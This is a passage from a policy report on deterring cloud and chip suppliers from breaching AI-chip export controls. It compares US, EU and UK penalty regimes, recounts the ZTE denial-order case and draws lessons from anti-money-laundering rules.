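The $252.5 million fine was about 1% of Applied Materials' revenue in fiscal year 2022, or less than four days of sales. The suspended denial is a far bigger threat. The company earned about 90% of its revenue abroad, or about $23 billion a year, and Mondaq's lawyers call a denial "effectively the death penalty" for such a company. Even a 1% chance of losing that revenue for one year means an expected loss of $230 million in sales, nearly as much as the fine. The threat deters only if the company believes BIS would carry it out.

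Criminal liability can also matter more than money. The criminal fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for a chip company, but individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years. Prosecutors have to prove that the breach was willful, which is difficult if a company has a written legal justification, even a wrong one. They secured a guilty plea from Cadence, a US maker of chip design software, over exports to China, as part of a $140 million resolution that included a settlement with BIS (NYU, *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties*, 2025).

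The effect on reputation is harder to estimate. SMIC, the main customer in the case, would not have punished Applied Materials for shipping it machines, but investors, lenders and governments might. According to Mondaq, a Treasury rule in force since September 2026 covers most US sanctions programs and requires the department to publish, at least monthly, the name of every company it penalizes under them. This publicity should matter most to cloud providers that sell to governments and banks.

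These costs all make deterrence stronger than Becker's condition suggests, but managers' incentives often weaken it. A manager who met a sales target in 2021 may have collected the bonus years before shareholders paid the fine in 2026. BIS says the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at Applied Materials, so they did face some consequences. But a manager who expects to change jobs within three years has little reason to worry about an investigation that takes five. BIS can also impose civil fines on individuals, and even a modest one might influence a manager more than a very large fine on the company.

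### Four ways to set the maximum

US export law bases its maximum fine on a fixed sum per violation and a multiple of the transaction's value. EU laws on technology companies mostly use a share of worldwide annual turnover, and often add periodic penalty payments that accrue daily until the company complies. The table applies each maximum to a company with Applied Materials' 2022 revenue of $25.8 billion. The EU laws would not have covered Applied Materials' shipments to SMIC, so the last column only compares the size of the penalties.

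| Type of maximum | Law | Maximum | Amount for a company of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | US export law | $374,474 per violation | $21 million for 56 violations |
| Multiple of the transaction | US export law | Twice the value | $252.5 million for the SMIC shipments |
| Share of turnover | NIS2 Directive, Article 34 | At least €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher, for "essential" entities | $516 million |
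| Share of turnover | AI Act, Article 101 | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | $774 million |
| Share of turnover | Digital Services Act, Articles 52 and 74 | 6% | $1.5 billion |
| Share of turnover | Digital Markets Act, Article 30 | 10%, or 20% for some repeat breaches | $2.6 billion, or $5.2 billion |
| Daily payment | Digital Services Act, Article 76, and Digital Markets Act, Article 31 | 5% of average daily turnover | $3.5 million a day |

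The NIS2 Directive is the most relevant EU law for a compute supplier because it places cybersecurity duties directly on cloud providers and data center operators. Each EU country sets its own maximum fine, which must be at least the amount in the table. Article 101 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, so the European Commission could use it against Google as a developer but not against a company that only rents out chips. The Digital Services Act deals mainly with illegal content and the transparency of online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act deals mainly with the market power of the largest platforms.

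Setting the maximum fine as a share of turnover produces very large maximums for large companies, but it also means that two suppliers can face different maximums for the same breach because one of them has an unrelated business, such as selling groceries. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, examined whether rich offenders should pay more. Economic analysis seems to imply that punishment should depend on the damage done and not on who did it. Friedman treated this as a special case of a broader rule that also accounts for the cost of deterring one more crime. A higher maximum for a large company is easiest to defend if the company gains more from the breach or is harder to deter. When neither is true, the regulator can impose less than the maximum.

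### What is the "transaction" when a customer rents?

The value of a chip sale is usually clear from its invoice. The value of the transaction is much less clear when a data center rents computing power to a Chinese company without the license that the remote access rule requires.

The penalty section of the statute does not define "transaction". Under BIS's guidance, the value of a lease of US items will generally be the value of the lease. But a cloud customer arguably buys a service rather than leasing anything, and BIS long held that the chips do not go to the user. Under the new rule, the breach is a transfer of the chips to a prohibited use, for which nobody issues an invoice. When BIS cannot otherwise establish the value, its guidance allows it to consider the market value of the items, the economic benefit to the company, or both.

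The choice makes a big difference. Suppose an operator in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company for 90 days at a price of $2.50 per chip per hour, with a profit margin of 50%, and that each chip has a market value of $25,000.

| What BIS counts as the value | Value | Maximum fine | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's profit | $2.7 million | $5.4 million | 50% |
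| The rent | $5.4 million | $10.8 million | 25% |
| The market value of the chips | $25 million | $50 million | 5.4% |

On these figures, basing the fine on the chips' market value would deter suppliers by far the most, but that basis is also the easiest to contest because the operator still has the chips and the customer used them for only three months. Rent seems a more natural basis under the guidance, but related companies can manipulate it. A Chinese-owned operator could charge its parent company almost no rent, which would reduce the maximum fine to $374,474. BIS could also try to charge several violations for one rental, such as one for each month, although its guidance says that in settlements it generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction.

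Setting the fine as a share of turnover avoids the problem of valuing a rental, but it works poorly for small operators that depend on one customer. Suppose an operator gets 60% of its revenue from a single Chinese company and keeps half of that as profit. A year of illegal service earns it a profit equal to 30% of its turnover. A fine of 3% or even 10% of turnover would not deter it, even if detection were certain. For Amazon or Microsoft, by contrast, 3% of turnover is far more than the profit on any ordinary customer.

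Daily payments suit an ongoing breach. The regulator has already found it, so p is close to one, and the payment only has to exceed the operator's daily profit, which is $30,000 in the Malaysian example. But daily payments leave the operator with the profit it has already earned, and a limit of 5% of daily turnover would be too low for the operator with one dominant customer.

No single type of maximum fine seems to work for every compute supplier. The best cap is probably the greater of a share of turnover and a multiple of the chips' market value, adjusted for how long the customer used them, with daily fines if the service continues. BIS could make part of this change without Congress by stating in its guidance how it will value rented computing power, though a company could still dispute that reading of the statute.

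### How far below the maximum do regulators stay?

Suppliers presumably judge their risk by the fines regulators actually impose. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, BIS sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025 and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, which brought in $108 million. Cadence accounted for $95 million of that, and the other 52 actions averaged about $250,000.

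Three companies that supplied SMIC or related companies paid very different shares of the maximum fine. Supply Chain Dive reports that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid a $500,000 fine over $17.1 million of shipments to a SMIC affiliate.

| Company | Value of the goods | Fine | Fine as a share of the value | Fine as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% | 1.5% |
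| Exyte (January 2026) | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% | 26% |
| Applied Materials (February 2026) | $126.25 million | $252.5 million | 200% | 100% |

GlobalFoundries and Exyte both reported their own violations, which lowers a fine, so the table does not show what BIS would have demanded if it had caught them. But a fine of 3% of the sale can't deter a company with a 50% margin, even if the company is certain to be caught.

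The European Commission has also stayed far below its maximums. In April 2025 it imposed its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. Each was about 0.14% of the company's annual turnover, or roughly 1.5% of the maximum. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It imposed a larger fine in an ordinary competition case in September 2025, €2.95 billion on Google over advertising technology, but this was still only about a tenth of competition law's limit of 10% of turnover. The Commission could not fine AI developers under Article 101 of the AI Act until August 2, 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use that power.

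Low early fines are partly reasonable, because companies were still learning what the new laws required. The Apple case also suggests that a threat of daily payments can change a company's conduct even when the fine is modest. The Commission gave Apple 60 days to change its App Store rules or risk such payments, and Apple announced changes as the deadline expired. At the limit of 5% of daily turnover, the payments would have been more than $50 million a day and would have exceeded the original fine in under two weeks. Apple said it disagreed with the decision, so it probably changed its rules because of the threat.

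### Should fines be larger?

The argument for larger fines follows from the detection rate. If BIS catches 10% of illegal sales at a 50% margin, the fine has to exceed five times the sale price to make such sales unprofitable on average, but the law allows only twice the price. Catching more would take BIS years of hiring, while Congress could raise the limit with a one-sentence amendment. The harm may also far exceed the supplier's profit. Chips that help a foreign military design weapons do the same damage whether the seller earned $1 million or $10 million from them.

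David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement unit, shares this view, though he has an interest in stronger powers. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), he told a House subcommittee that current fines "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared the fixed sum of about $374,000 per violation with about $1.2 million in arms-export law. Raising the fixed sum would matter only for small transactions. At $1.2 million each, Applied Materials' 56 violations would have come to $67 million, much less than it paid. Raising the multiple of the transaction's value would do more to deter large sales of AI chips. If it rose from two to four, the detection rate needed to deter violations would fall to 12.5% at a 50% profit margin and 18.75% at a 75% margin.

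Kessler, the head of BIS, said in his July 2026 testimony that too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", but that this had changed. BIS's civil and criminal penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026). This increase is evidence of tougher enforcement but not yet of better compliance, since total penalties also rise when companies commit more breaches. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (September 2026) noted that legislation pending in Congress could raise fines again.

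The main argument against larger fines is that suppliers would turn away innocent customers. Suppose a cloud provider thinks there is a chance s that a new customer is a front for a Chinese company. It earns m × V if it accepts the customer and risks a fine of k times the sale. It will refuse when

s > m / (p × k)

With a 50% margin and a 25% detection rate, a fine of twice the sale makes the provider refuse only customers it is certain are fronts. A fine of ten times the sale makes it refuse anyone with more than a 20% chance of being one, including many who are probably innocent. A chip shortage makes this worse, because the provider loses little by refusing a customer when others are waiting for the same chips. The refused customer bears most of the loss.

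The danger is greater when companies can't easily tell what the law requires. BIS's settlement with Cadence was based partly on what the company had reason to know, not only on what it knew. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warned that BIS was putting more emphasis on enforcement while engaging less with industry. A supplier will tend to refuse a sale if it can't get an answer from BIS and could owe several times the sale's value for guessing wrong.

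The objection that suppliers would pass the fines on to their customers seems less serious. A supplier that already charges as much as the market will bear can't recover a past fine by raising its prices. It can treat the risk of future fines as a cost of each sale, but that cost is small. If 1% of customers are fronts, BIS catches a quarter of them and the fine is twice the sale, the expected cost is 0.5% of revenue. If the fine is ten times the sale, it is 2.5%. The staff and software needed for customer checks could easily cost more than that.

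The stronger objection to higher fines is that they would make suppliers too cautious, but this applies mainly to suppliers that tried to comply and made a mistake, not to those that deliberately put false labels on servers. Congress could raise the maximum for deliberate or concealed breaches and keep it low for suppliers that made proper checks, which would also make checking a customer more attractive than refusing one. BIS already makes a similar distinction in its guidance, although the Applied Materials case shows that it will sometimes demand the maximum even when it accepts that the breach was a misunderstanding.

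Better detection alone would not solve over-caution, because the provider's decision to refuse depends on p as well as k. Better information for suppliers would help more. For example, many suppliers presumably had to guess about Megaspeed until BIS put it on the Entity List.

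## What can a regulator do to a supplier that too many others depend on?

If fines are too small to deter a supplier, a regulator can threaten to exclude it from the market. The threat works well against a small reseller that few customers would miss. But a large supplier like Amazon or Nvidia can guess that the regulator will not carry it out, because exclusion would also hurt the hospitals, banks and government departments that rely on what the supplier sells.

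A harsh penalty can deter a supplier less than a milder one if the supplier doesn't expect it. Suppose a cloud provider gains $1 billion by neglecting its customer checks. Exclusion would cost it $50 billion, but it puts the chance of that at 1%, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion and it keeps neglecting them. A six-month ban on new customers would cost it only $5 billion, but if it puts the chance of a ban at 30%, its expected loss is $1.5 billion and it does the checks. A regulator should therefore look for a measure that costs the supplier a lot but does little harm to its customers, because the supplier is more likely to expect it to be used.

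Financial regulators have some data on how much customers depend on outside technology. Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29% of them, or roughly 980, began with a failure at an outside provider, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Most of the year's incidents caused little or no disruption, but a regulator that suddenly excluded a large cloud provider would cause far more.

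### How a denial order works

The harshest measure BIS can take without going to court is a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in trade in items under US export control. It also bars everyone else from exporting such items to the company, financing its purchases of them, or installing, maintaining or repairing the ones it already has.

BIS often suspends a denial order as part of a settlement, as it did with Applied Materials. The company keeps its export privileges as long as it meets certain conditions for a set number of years. If it breaks a condition, BIS notifies it, considers its response and can then activate the order. BIS does not have to prove the original breaches again, so it can act quickly.

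No large cloud provider has faced such an order, and its effects would depend on where the provider's servers are. BIS's usual wording covers goods that have left the United States or are about to. An American provider could probably keep buying chips for a data center in Virginia, but it could not equip or repair one in Frankfurt. Much of the harm would therefore fall on customers abroad, whose governments would presumably protest.

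### ZTE in 2018

BIS did carry out the threat against one large company. ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, admitted 380 violations in March 2017, including illegal shipments to North Korea, a conspiracy to supply Iran and efforts to obstruct the investigation. It agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which BIS suspended $300 million. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it. ZTE's record was bad even for such cases, since in early 2016 it had set up a team of employees to destroy or hide evidence of its Iranian business.

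The breach that triggered the ban was much smaller. ZTE had told the US government in two letters that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, it emerged that ZTE had not sent the reprimands it had described, and that all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters. BIS replied in its order (Federal Register, 2018) that ZTE had acted illogically throughout the investigation, and that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million probably wouldn't either. BIS activated the denial order on April 15, 33 days after notifying the company.

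ZTE's question is reasonable, because a company that weighed its risks as Becker's theory assumes would have sent the letters. Perhaps its managers did not believe that BIS would punish the company so severely. The people who protected the bonuses may also have cared more about their colleagues than about a loss that shareholders would bear.

US companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra's *BIS Activates Export Denial*. ZTE could not replace them quickly. On May 9, less than four weeks after the order, it told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World’s Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). The ban also affected network operators and owners of ZTE phones around the world, according to the legal alert *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement*.

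BIS agreed to a new settlement in June. ZTE paid $1 billion and deposited another $400 million in an American bank. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the ban on July 13, 89 days into its seven-year term.

The case is only partial evidence that governments can't keep such a ban in place. President Trump said publicly in May 2018 that he was working with China's president to get ZTE back into business, and he cited jobs lost in China rather than stranded phone networks. The United States was also negotiating with China over trade. Many members of Congress wanted to keep the ban, and the Senate was preparing to vote on blocking the settlement, according to The Express Tribune. A government with different priorities might have let ZTE collapse. But ZTE had competitors that sold similar equipment, and few Americans depended on it, so a similar ban on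 Amazon or Microsoft would be much harder to maintain.

The ban still led to a tougher settlement. In June, ZTE accepted terms it would hardly have accepted in March. It also reported a net loss of 7.8 billion yuan for the first half of 2018, according to Caixin Global's *ZTE Faces Renewed US Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025), although the $1 billion payment alone was worth about 6.5 billion yuan at the time.

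### The deposit and the monitor

The new settlement replaced the ban with measures that hurt ZTE but not its customers. The simplest measure is a deposit. BIS's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018) put the $400 million in escrow, where a bank holds it for both sides, for a ten-year probation period. If ZTE breaks a condition, BIS can take some or all of the money without having to find ZTE's assets or sue for them, and no phone network stops working. The weakness of a deposit is that the same $400 million would worry Amazon far less than a company like ZTE.

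ZTE also had 30 days to replace its entire board and dismiss all leaders at or above senior vice president. This penalty falls on the people who make decisions and causes customers little trouble, though it may punish some managers who did nothing wrong.

The third part was an outside monitor, whom the settlement calls a "special compliance coordinator". BIS selects the monitor, and ZTE pays for the monitor and a staff of at least six. The monitor reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board. ZTE must give the monitor access to the staff, records and facilities connected with export compliance, and may not withhold documents by claiming legal privilege. If ZTE objects to something the monitor does and the two cannot agree, BIS decides.

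A monitor lets a regulator see inside a company for years, which occasional inspections cannot do, but employees can still hide things from a monitor. ZTE had earlier deceived its own outside lawyers and forensic accountants, who then passed false statements to the government without knowing it. ZTE had also agreed in 2017 to a monitor appointed by a US court, according to Compliance Week's *The ZTE Department of Commerce monitor*, yet BIS uncovered the false letters through its own request for records. At a cloud provider, a monitor would probably be most useful for testing a sample of customer checks each month. Customers would want assurance that the monitor would protect their commercial secrets.

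The settlement also includes a new ten-year suspended denial order, which runs until June 2028. The threat is credible in that BIS has already banned ZTE once, but ZTE also knows how quickly the government relented. The 2018 agreement still mattered in December 2025, when The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US* reported that the Justice Department was investigating ZTE for bribery in South America and that the agreement complicated any settlement.

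### How the EU oversees the cloud providers that banks use

The EU has tried to supervise important suppliers continuously instead of waiting for a serious breach. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers technology companies that serve banks, insurers and other financial firms. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 of these companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical third-party providers, which brings them under direct oversight. The authorities studied the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish List Of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*, they considered how much firms used each provider for important functions and how easily firms could replace it. The providers were therefore designated partly because they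 would be difficult to exclude.

Each provider has a lead overseer, which is the EU authority for banking, insurance or securities markets, depending on which kind of firm uses the provider most. A joint team with staff from national regulators helps with inspections, which the provider pays for. DORA is meant to keep financial services running, and it does not require a cloud provider to find out which AI models its customers train.

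Article 35 lets the lead overseer demand information, carry out inspections, issue recommendations and ask for reports on what the provider has done about them. The recommendations can address specific matters such as encryption, software updates, contract terms or the use of a particular foreign subcontractor. According to the text in Springlex's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022), the overseer must impose daily penalty payments on a provider that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report, once it has had at least 30 days to comply. But Article 35 sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, so a provider that cooperates with inspections and reports truthfully could ignore every recommendation without owing a payment.

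The payments are also small. They may not exceed 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, and they stop after six months. If T is annual turnover, the most a provider can owe is

0.01 × (T / 365) × 182.5 = 0.005 × T

or 0.5% of annual turnover. A provider with a turnover of $100 billion would pay up to $2.7 million a day and $500 million in total. The AI Act's maximum of 3% for developers of general-purpose models is six times as high. A provider that expected an inspection to reveal problems costing 1% of its turnover to fix would save money by refusing entry and paying.

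The maximum penalty may be lower still, because Article 35 refers to the provider's turnover and does not mention its corporate group. If the designated company is a European subsidiary with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum could be $100 million, even if the group's turnover is many times larger. American companies' subsidiaries are on the list because a foreign provider must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of designation, so that overseers can enforce their penalties. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

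A provider that rejects a recommendation mainly risks its reputation. Under Article 42 (official text on EUR-Lex), it has 60 days to say that it will follow the recommendation or explain why it won't. If it doesn't reply, or the overseer finds the explanation insufficient, the overseer must publicly name the provider and describe the problem. This could hurt a company that sells security and reliability to banks. But the overseer must not publish if doing so could seriously endanger financial stability or cause disproportionate damage, and that exception is most likely to apply to the largest providers.

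### Can regulators order banks to leave a provider?

Article 42 allows the regulators that supervise financial firms to order those firms, as a last resort, to suspend their use of a provider's service, partly or completely, until the provider has dealt with the risk. Where necessary, they can order firms to end their contracts with the provider. These regulators are mostly national, but the European Central Bank decides for the eurozone's largest banks.

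The procedure is slow. The overseer has up to three months after an inspection to issue recommendations, and the provider has 60 days to respond. The regulator must then warn a bank that has not managed the risk properly, and the bank has up to 60 days to fix the problem through its contracts. If everyone used all the time allowed, about seven months would pass between the inspection and an order. The regulator must also give the bank enough time to move its work safely, which could take much longer for a bank that runs its main systems on one cloud.

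Regulators must consider how serious the provider's failure is, whether it was deliberate, and whether leaving the provider would put the bank's operations at risk. The last requirement protects customers, but it also makes the hardest provider to replace the least likely to lose its customers. National regulators may also disagree, and the lead overseer can only send them a non-binding, confidential opinion to encourage a common approach.

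An order of this kind still has some advantages over a denial order. The regulator already supervises the bank, so it can easily check whether the bank has obeyed. The regulator can also start with one service or one group of banks, and the order does not affect hospitals that use the same provider. The threat alone may work, because a bank that fears such an order will press the provider to change or will sign its next contract with a competitor.

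*DORA*, a guide by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains that companies do not need a license to run a critical technology service, so regulators have none to revoke if a company ignores their recommendations.

### What overseers have done in 2026

Overseers have spent most of the first year setting up supervision. According to Mondaq's *Looking Back To Navigate Forward*, the authorities' annual reports, published between March and July 2026, show a move from writing rules to enforcing them, although the authorities are still developing parts of DORA. EBA's *DORA oversight* page and the equivalent page from EIOPA, the insurance authority, explain the inspection teams and procedures but mention no penalty on a provider. The September 2026 copy of EIOPA's page also mentions no public naming of a provider. Article 35 requires overseers to publish every daily payment they impose, with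 narrow exceptions, so they have probably imposed none.

On July 31, 2026, the three authorities issued a joint statement on the risks that frontier models pose to financial firms' technology, and asked the firms to strengthen their defenses against cyberattacks. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement places no new legal duties on technology providers, but that the authorities expect financial firms to examine providers more closely and ask for more in their contracts. The authorities are again relying on customers to influence suppliers.

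### The UK regime

The UK has a similar regime, but its regulators can give providers binding instructions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created the regime in 2023. The Treasury designates companies as critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly.

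The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no supplier until the Treasury made its first designations on July 13, 2026. It chose Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, naming a UK or European subsidiary of each, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury earlier that year to designate AI and cloud providers. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

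UK regulators can demand information, test a provider's resilience, and make and enforce rules for critical third parties. Their oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so it excludes Amazon's shops and, presumably, most of the computing power Amazon rents to AI developers. Designation is not an authorization to do business, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators therefore have no license to revoke, but under the 2023 legislation they can publicly censure a provider that breaks the rules, attach conditions to its services, or bar it from supplying financial firms. A ban can be limited to future services, leaving existing ones running. The legislation does not appear to let regulators fine a provider.

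The table compares the main powers.

| | US denial order | EU oversight under DORA | UK critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the supplier | Full ban, or a suspended ban with conditions | Recommendations | Binding rules and directions |
| Money | Separate civil fines, sometimes with a deposit | Daily payments of up to about 0.5% of annual turnover, only for failing to cooperate | Apparently none |
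| Exclusion | From trade in items under US export control | Regulators can order financial firms to stop using a service | Regulators can bar the supplier from serving financial firms |
| Experience so far | ZTE stopped its main operations, and BIS lifted the ban after 89 days | No penalty announced on the authorities' oversight pages | First designations in July 2026, no known sanctions |

As written, the UK's powers seem better suited to a supplier that too many others depend on. Regulators can order it to fix a problem and can limit its new business without disturbing current customers. The EU's advantage is its daily payment, a simple way to make a company hand over information. EU and UK regulators have signed an agreement to share information about the providers they both oversee, so each could benefit from the other's powers.

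### Which partial measures would suppliers take seriously?

A ban on new customers looks attractive because existing customers keep their service. Suppose a cloud provider sells $100 billion of services a year and is growing by 50% a year, slightly less than the cloud market as a whole in the third quarter of 2026. Over six months, its annual rate of sales would rise by about $22.5 billion. If a third of that growth came from new customers, a six-month ban would make it lose about $7.5 billion in sales a year for as long as those customers stayed with its competitors. Each year's lost sales would be 15 times the DORA maximum for a company of this size.

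The chip shortage undermines this calculation, though, because a provider with a long waiting list could rent the same chips to its existing customers and lose almost nothing. The regulator would also have to limit what existing customers can add, which could hurt a hospital that needs more storage.

A regulator can avoid most of this problem by restricting a single product line. It could stop a provider from renting out additional large groups of AI chips, to new or existing customers, and leave email, databases and storage alone. The harm would fall mainly on AI developers waiting for more capacity. The provider would lose some of its fastest-growing business, which fits the offense because that is the business where it neglected its duties. BIS can already do something similar abroad. It can send an is-informed letter requiring a license for new chips at certain data centers, then refuse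 the license until the operator improves its checks. Chips already installed would keep running.

This would be harder to use against Nvidia, because AI chips are most of its business and nearly every AI company wants them. A regulator could instead limit Nvidia's sales by destination, for example by refusing licenses for a country where its distributors had repeatedly failed to check buyers. Customers there would suffer for Nvidia's failings, but they would be a small part of the world market.

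BIS once tried a ban with a renewable exemption. It put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016 but soon issued a temporary license that let trade continue, and extended it repeatedly, according to Akin Gump's *Denial of Export Privileges for ZTE*. ZTE began correcting its earlier false statements that April, so the pressure may have helped. But in November, while it still depended on the license, ZTE sent the first of its false letters about discipline. A company that receives repeated extensions may come to expect the next one.

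Orders to customers seem most useful in industries that a regulator already supervises. A financial regulator could tell banks not to put new systems on a provider's cloud, which would be much less risky than telling them to leave. Such an order would work poorly if banks bring the provider only a small share of its revenue. It is also somewhat unfair to banks, which have to change their plans because of the provider's failure, although they did choose the provider.

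The most credible combination is probably a large deposit, a monitor, and a limit on new AI capacity if the provider still does not comply. Regulators could keep full exclusion as a suspended threat, which they can make more believable by preparing customers for it. DORA requires financial firms to have exit plans for their important technology services. Form3, a payments company on the UK list, says it runs on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails. Every bank that could do the same would make it a little easier for a regulator to exclude a provider. But the preparation is expensive, and with chips in short supply, the other clouds might not have room for everyone who left.

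## What happened when banks were made to police their customers?

For more than fifty years, governments have made banks help catch criminals. Egan and Heim modeled their customer checks for compute on those rules. Bank reports clearly help investigators who already have a suspect, but nobody has shown that the rules stop much money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. The rules have also led some banks to turn away lawful customers.

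### A bank's duties, in order

The US rules date from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the act. According to the Federal Register, a bank must have a compliance program with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Under that program, the bank handles a customer in roughly the following order.

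The bank first establishes who the customer is and, for a company, who owns or controls it. Ownership recently became harder to verify. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to the government, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A front company formed in Delaware can therefore tell its bank, or its cloud provider, who owns it without having filed the same information with the Treasury. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* that FinCEN is also preparing a new rule on what banks themselves must find out about owners.

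Next, the bank rates the customer's risk based on the customer's business, location and expected use of the account. A company that sends cash abroad gets a higher rating than a dentist. The bank then monitors transactions, usually with software that flags any that are unusual for that customer so staff can examine them.

If staff can't explain what they see, the bank files a suspicious activity report. eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks* requires one for transactions of at least $5,000 that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve criminal money, evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. The bank has 30 days to report, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect, and must keep the supporting documents for five years. This standard resembles "knowledge" in export law, but the consequence is milder. A bank has to report its suspicion and may often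 keep the customer, while a chip seller that can't resolve a warning sign has to stop the sale or get a license.

The bank must not tell anyone involved that it has filed a report, since a suspect who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. But it can say more than many banks assumed. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the banking regulators, confirms that a bank may discuss the transactions and tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. It still can't reveal that a report exists, even if the customer could guess.

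Finally, under U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, the bank and its employees are not liable to any person for reporting a possible violation or for failing to tell the customer about the report. The government can still take action against the bank. The statute does not explicitly require the bank to have acted in good faith, and courts have disagreed about how far the protection extends, according to Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018). In one case that FindLaw reproduces, a district court held in 2001 that Banco Popular had absolute immunity from a lawsuit by a customer named Stoutt.

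### What investigators do with 4.8 million reports

Banks and other institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about 13,000 a day. They also filed 21.5 million reports on cash transactions above $10,000, which require no suspicion.

There seems to be no official figure for the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use. The closest figure comes from GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), which found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. Investigators probably read a larger share of suspicious activity reports, because a bank has already flagged the activity in them.

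The most informative figures come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In 88.6% of the cases they opened in fiscal year 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one report filed by a bank, but only 11.7% of their investigations started from one. The first figure overstates how much the reports contribute, because it includes routine cash reports and people the IRS would have caught anyway. The second probably understates it, because a report can reveal a bank account or an accomplice in a case that began with a tip.

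The FBI's numbers suggest something similar. Subjects of five of its programs, including complex financial crime and international terrorism, appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total. Other agencies use the reports too, and some become useful years later, so the share of reports that prove useful must be higher. Still, most reports probably contribute to no case.

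Investigators say they value the reports. More than 72% of the personnel surveyed at six federal agencies had used bank reports in investigations, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91% of respondents called the data valuable. But people who rarely use the database had little reason to answer, and FinCEN acknowledges that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. Response rates for the 2018–2022 surveys were only 2 to 10%, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024).

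Banks get little help writing better reports. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track which reports were useful, so FinCEN can't pass that information on. A bank risks a penalty for failing to file a report but not for filing an unneeded one, so it has good reason to file when in doubt.

### How much criminal money do the rules stop?

The best-known estimate, published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, is that authorities worldwide seize or freeze well under 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably around 0.2%. The figure is old, and it is very rough because nobody can count criminal income directly. It also leaves out crimes that people did not commit because the proceeds were too hard to spend, so it would miss most of the rules' effect if they work mainly by deterrence.

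The United States doesn't have good figures of its own. GAO found in 2024 that no government-wide data existed on the results of illicit finance investigations. According to partial data, 971 defendants charged under money-laundering laws were found guilty in fiscal year 2022, a year when 4.3 million suspicious activity reports were filed. This comparison understates the reports' usefulness because they also support prosecutions for fraud or drug trafficking, but the missing data are a serious failing in a system this old.

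The system does much better when someone tells a bank what to look for. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in online thefts to a FinCEN program that contacts foreign authorities quickly, and those authorities froze half of the money. FinCEN can also ask institutions to search for named suspects. It sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 matches, about nine per subject. These cases are easier because the suspicion already exists, but they suggest that a regulator should give suppliers names to search for in addition to waiting for their reports.
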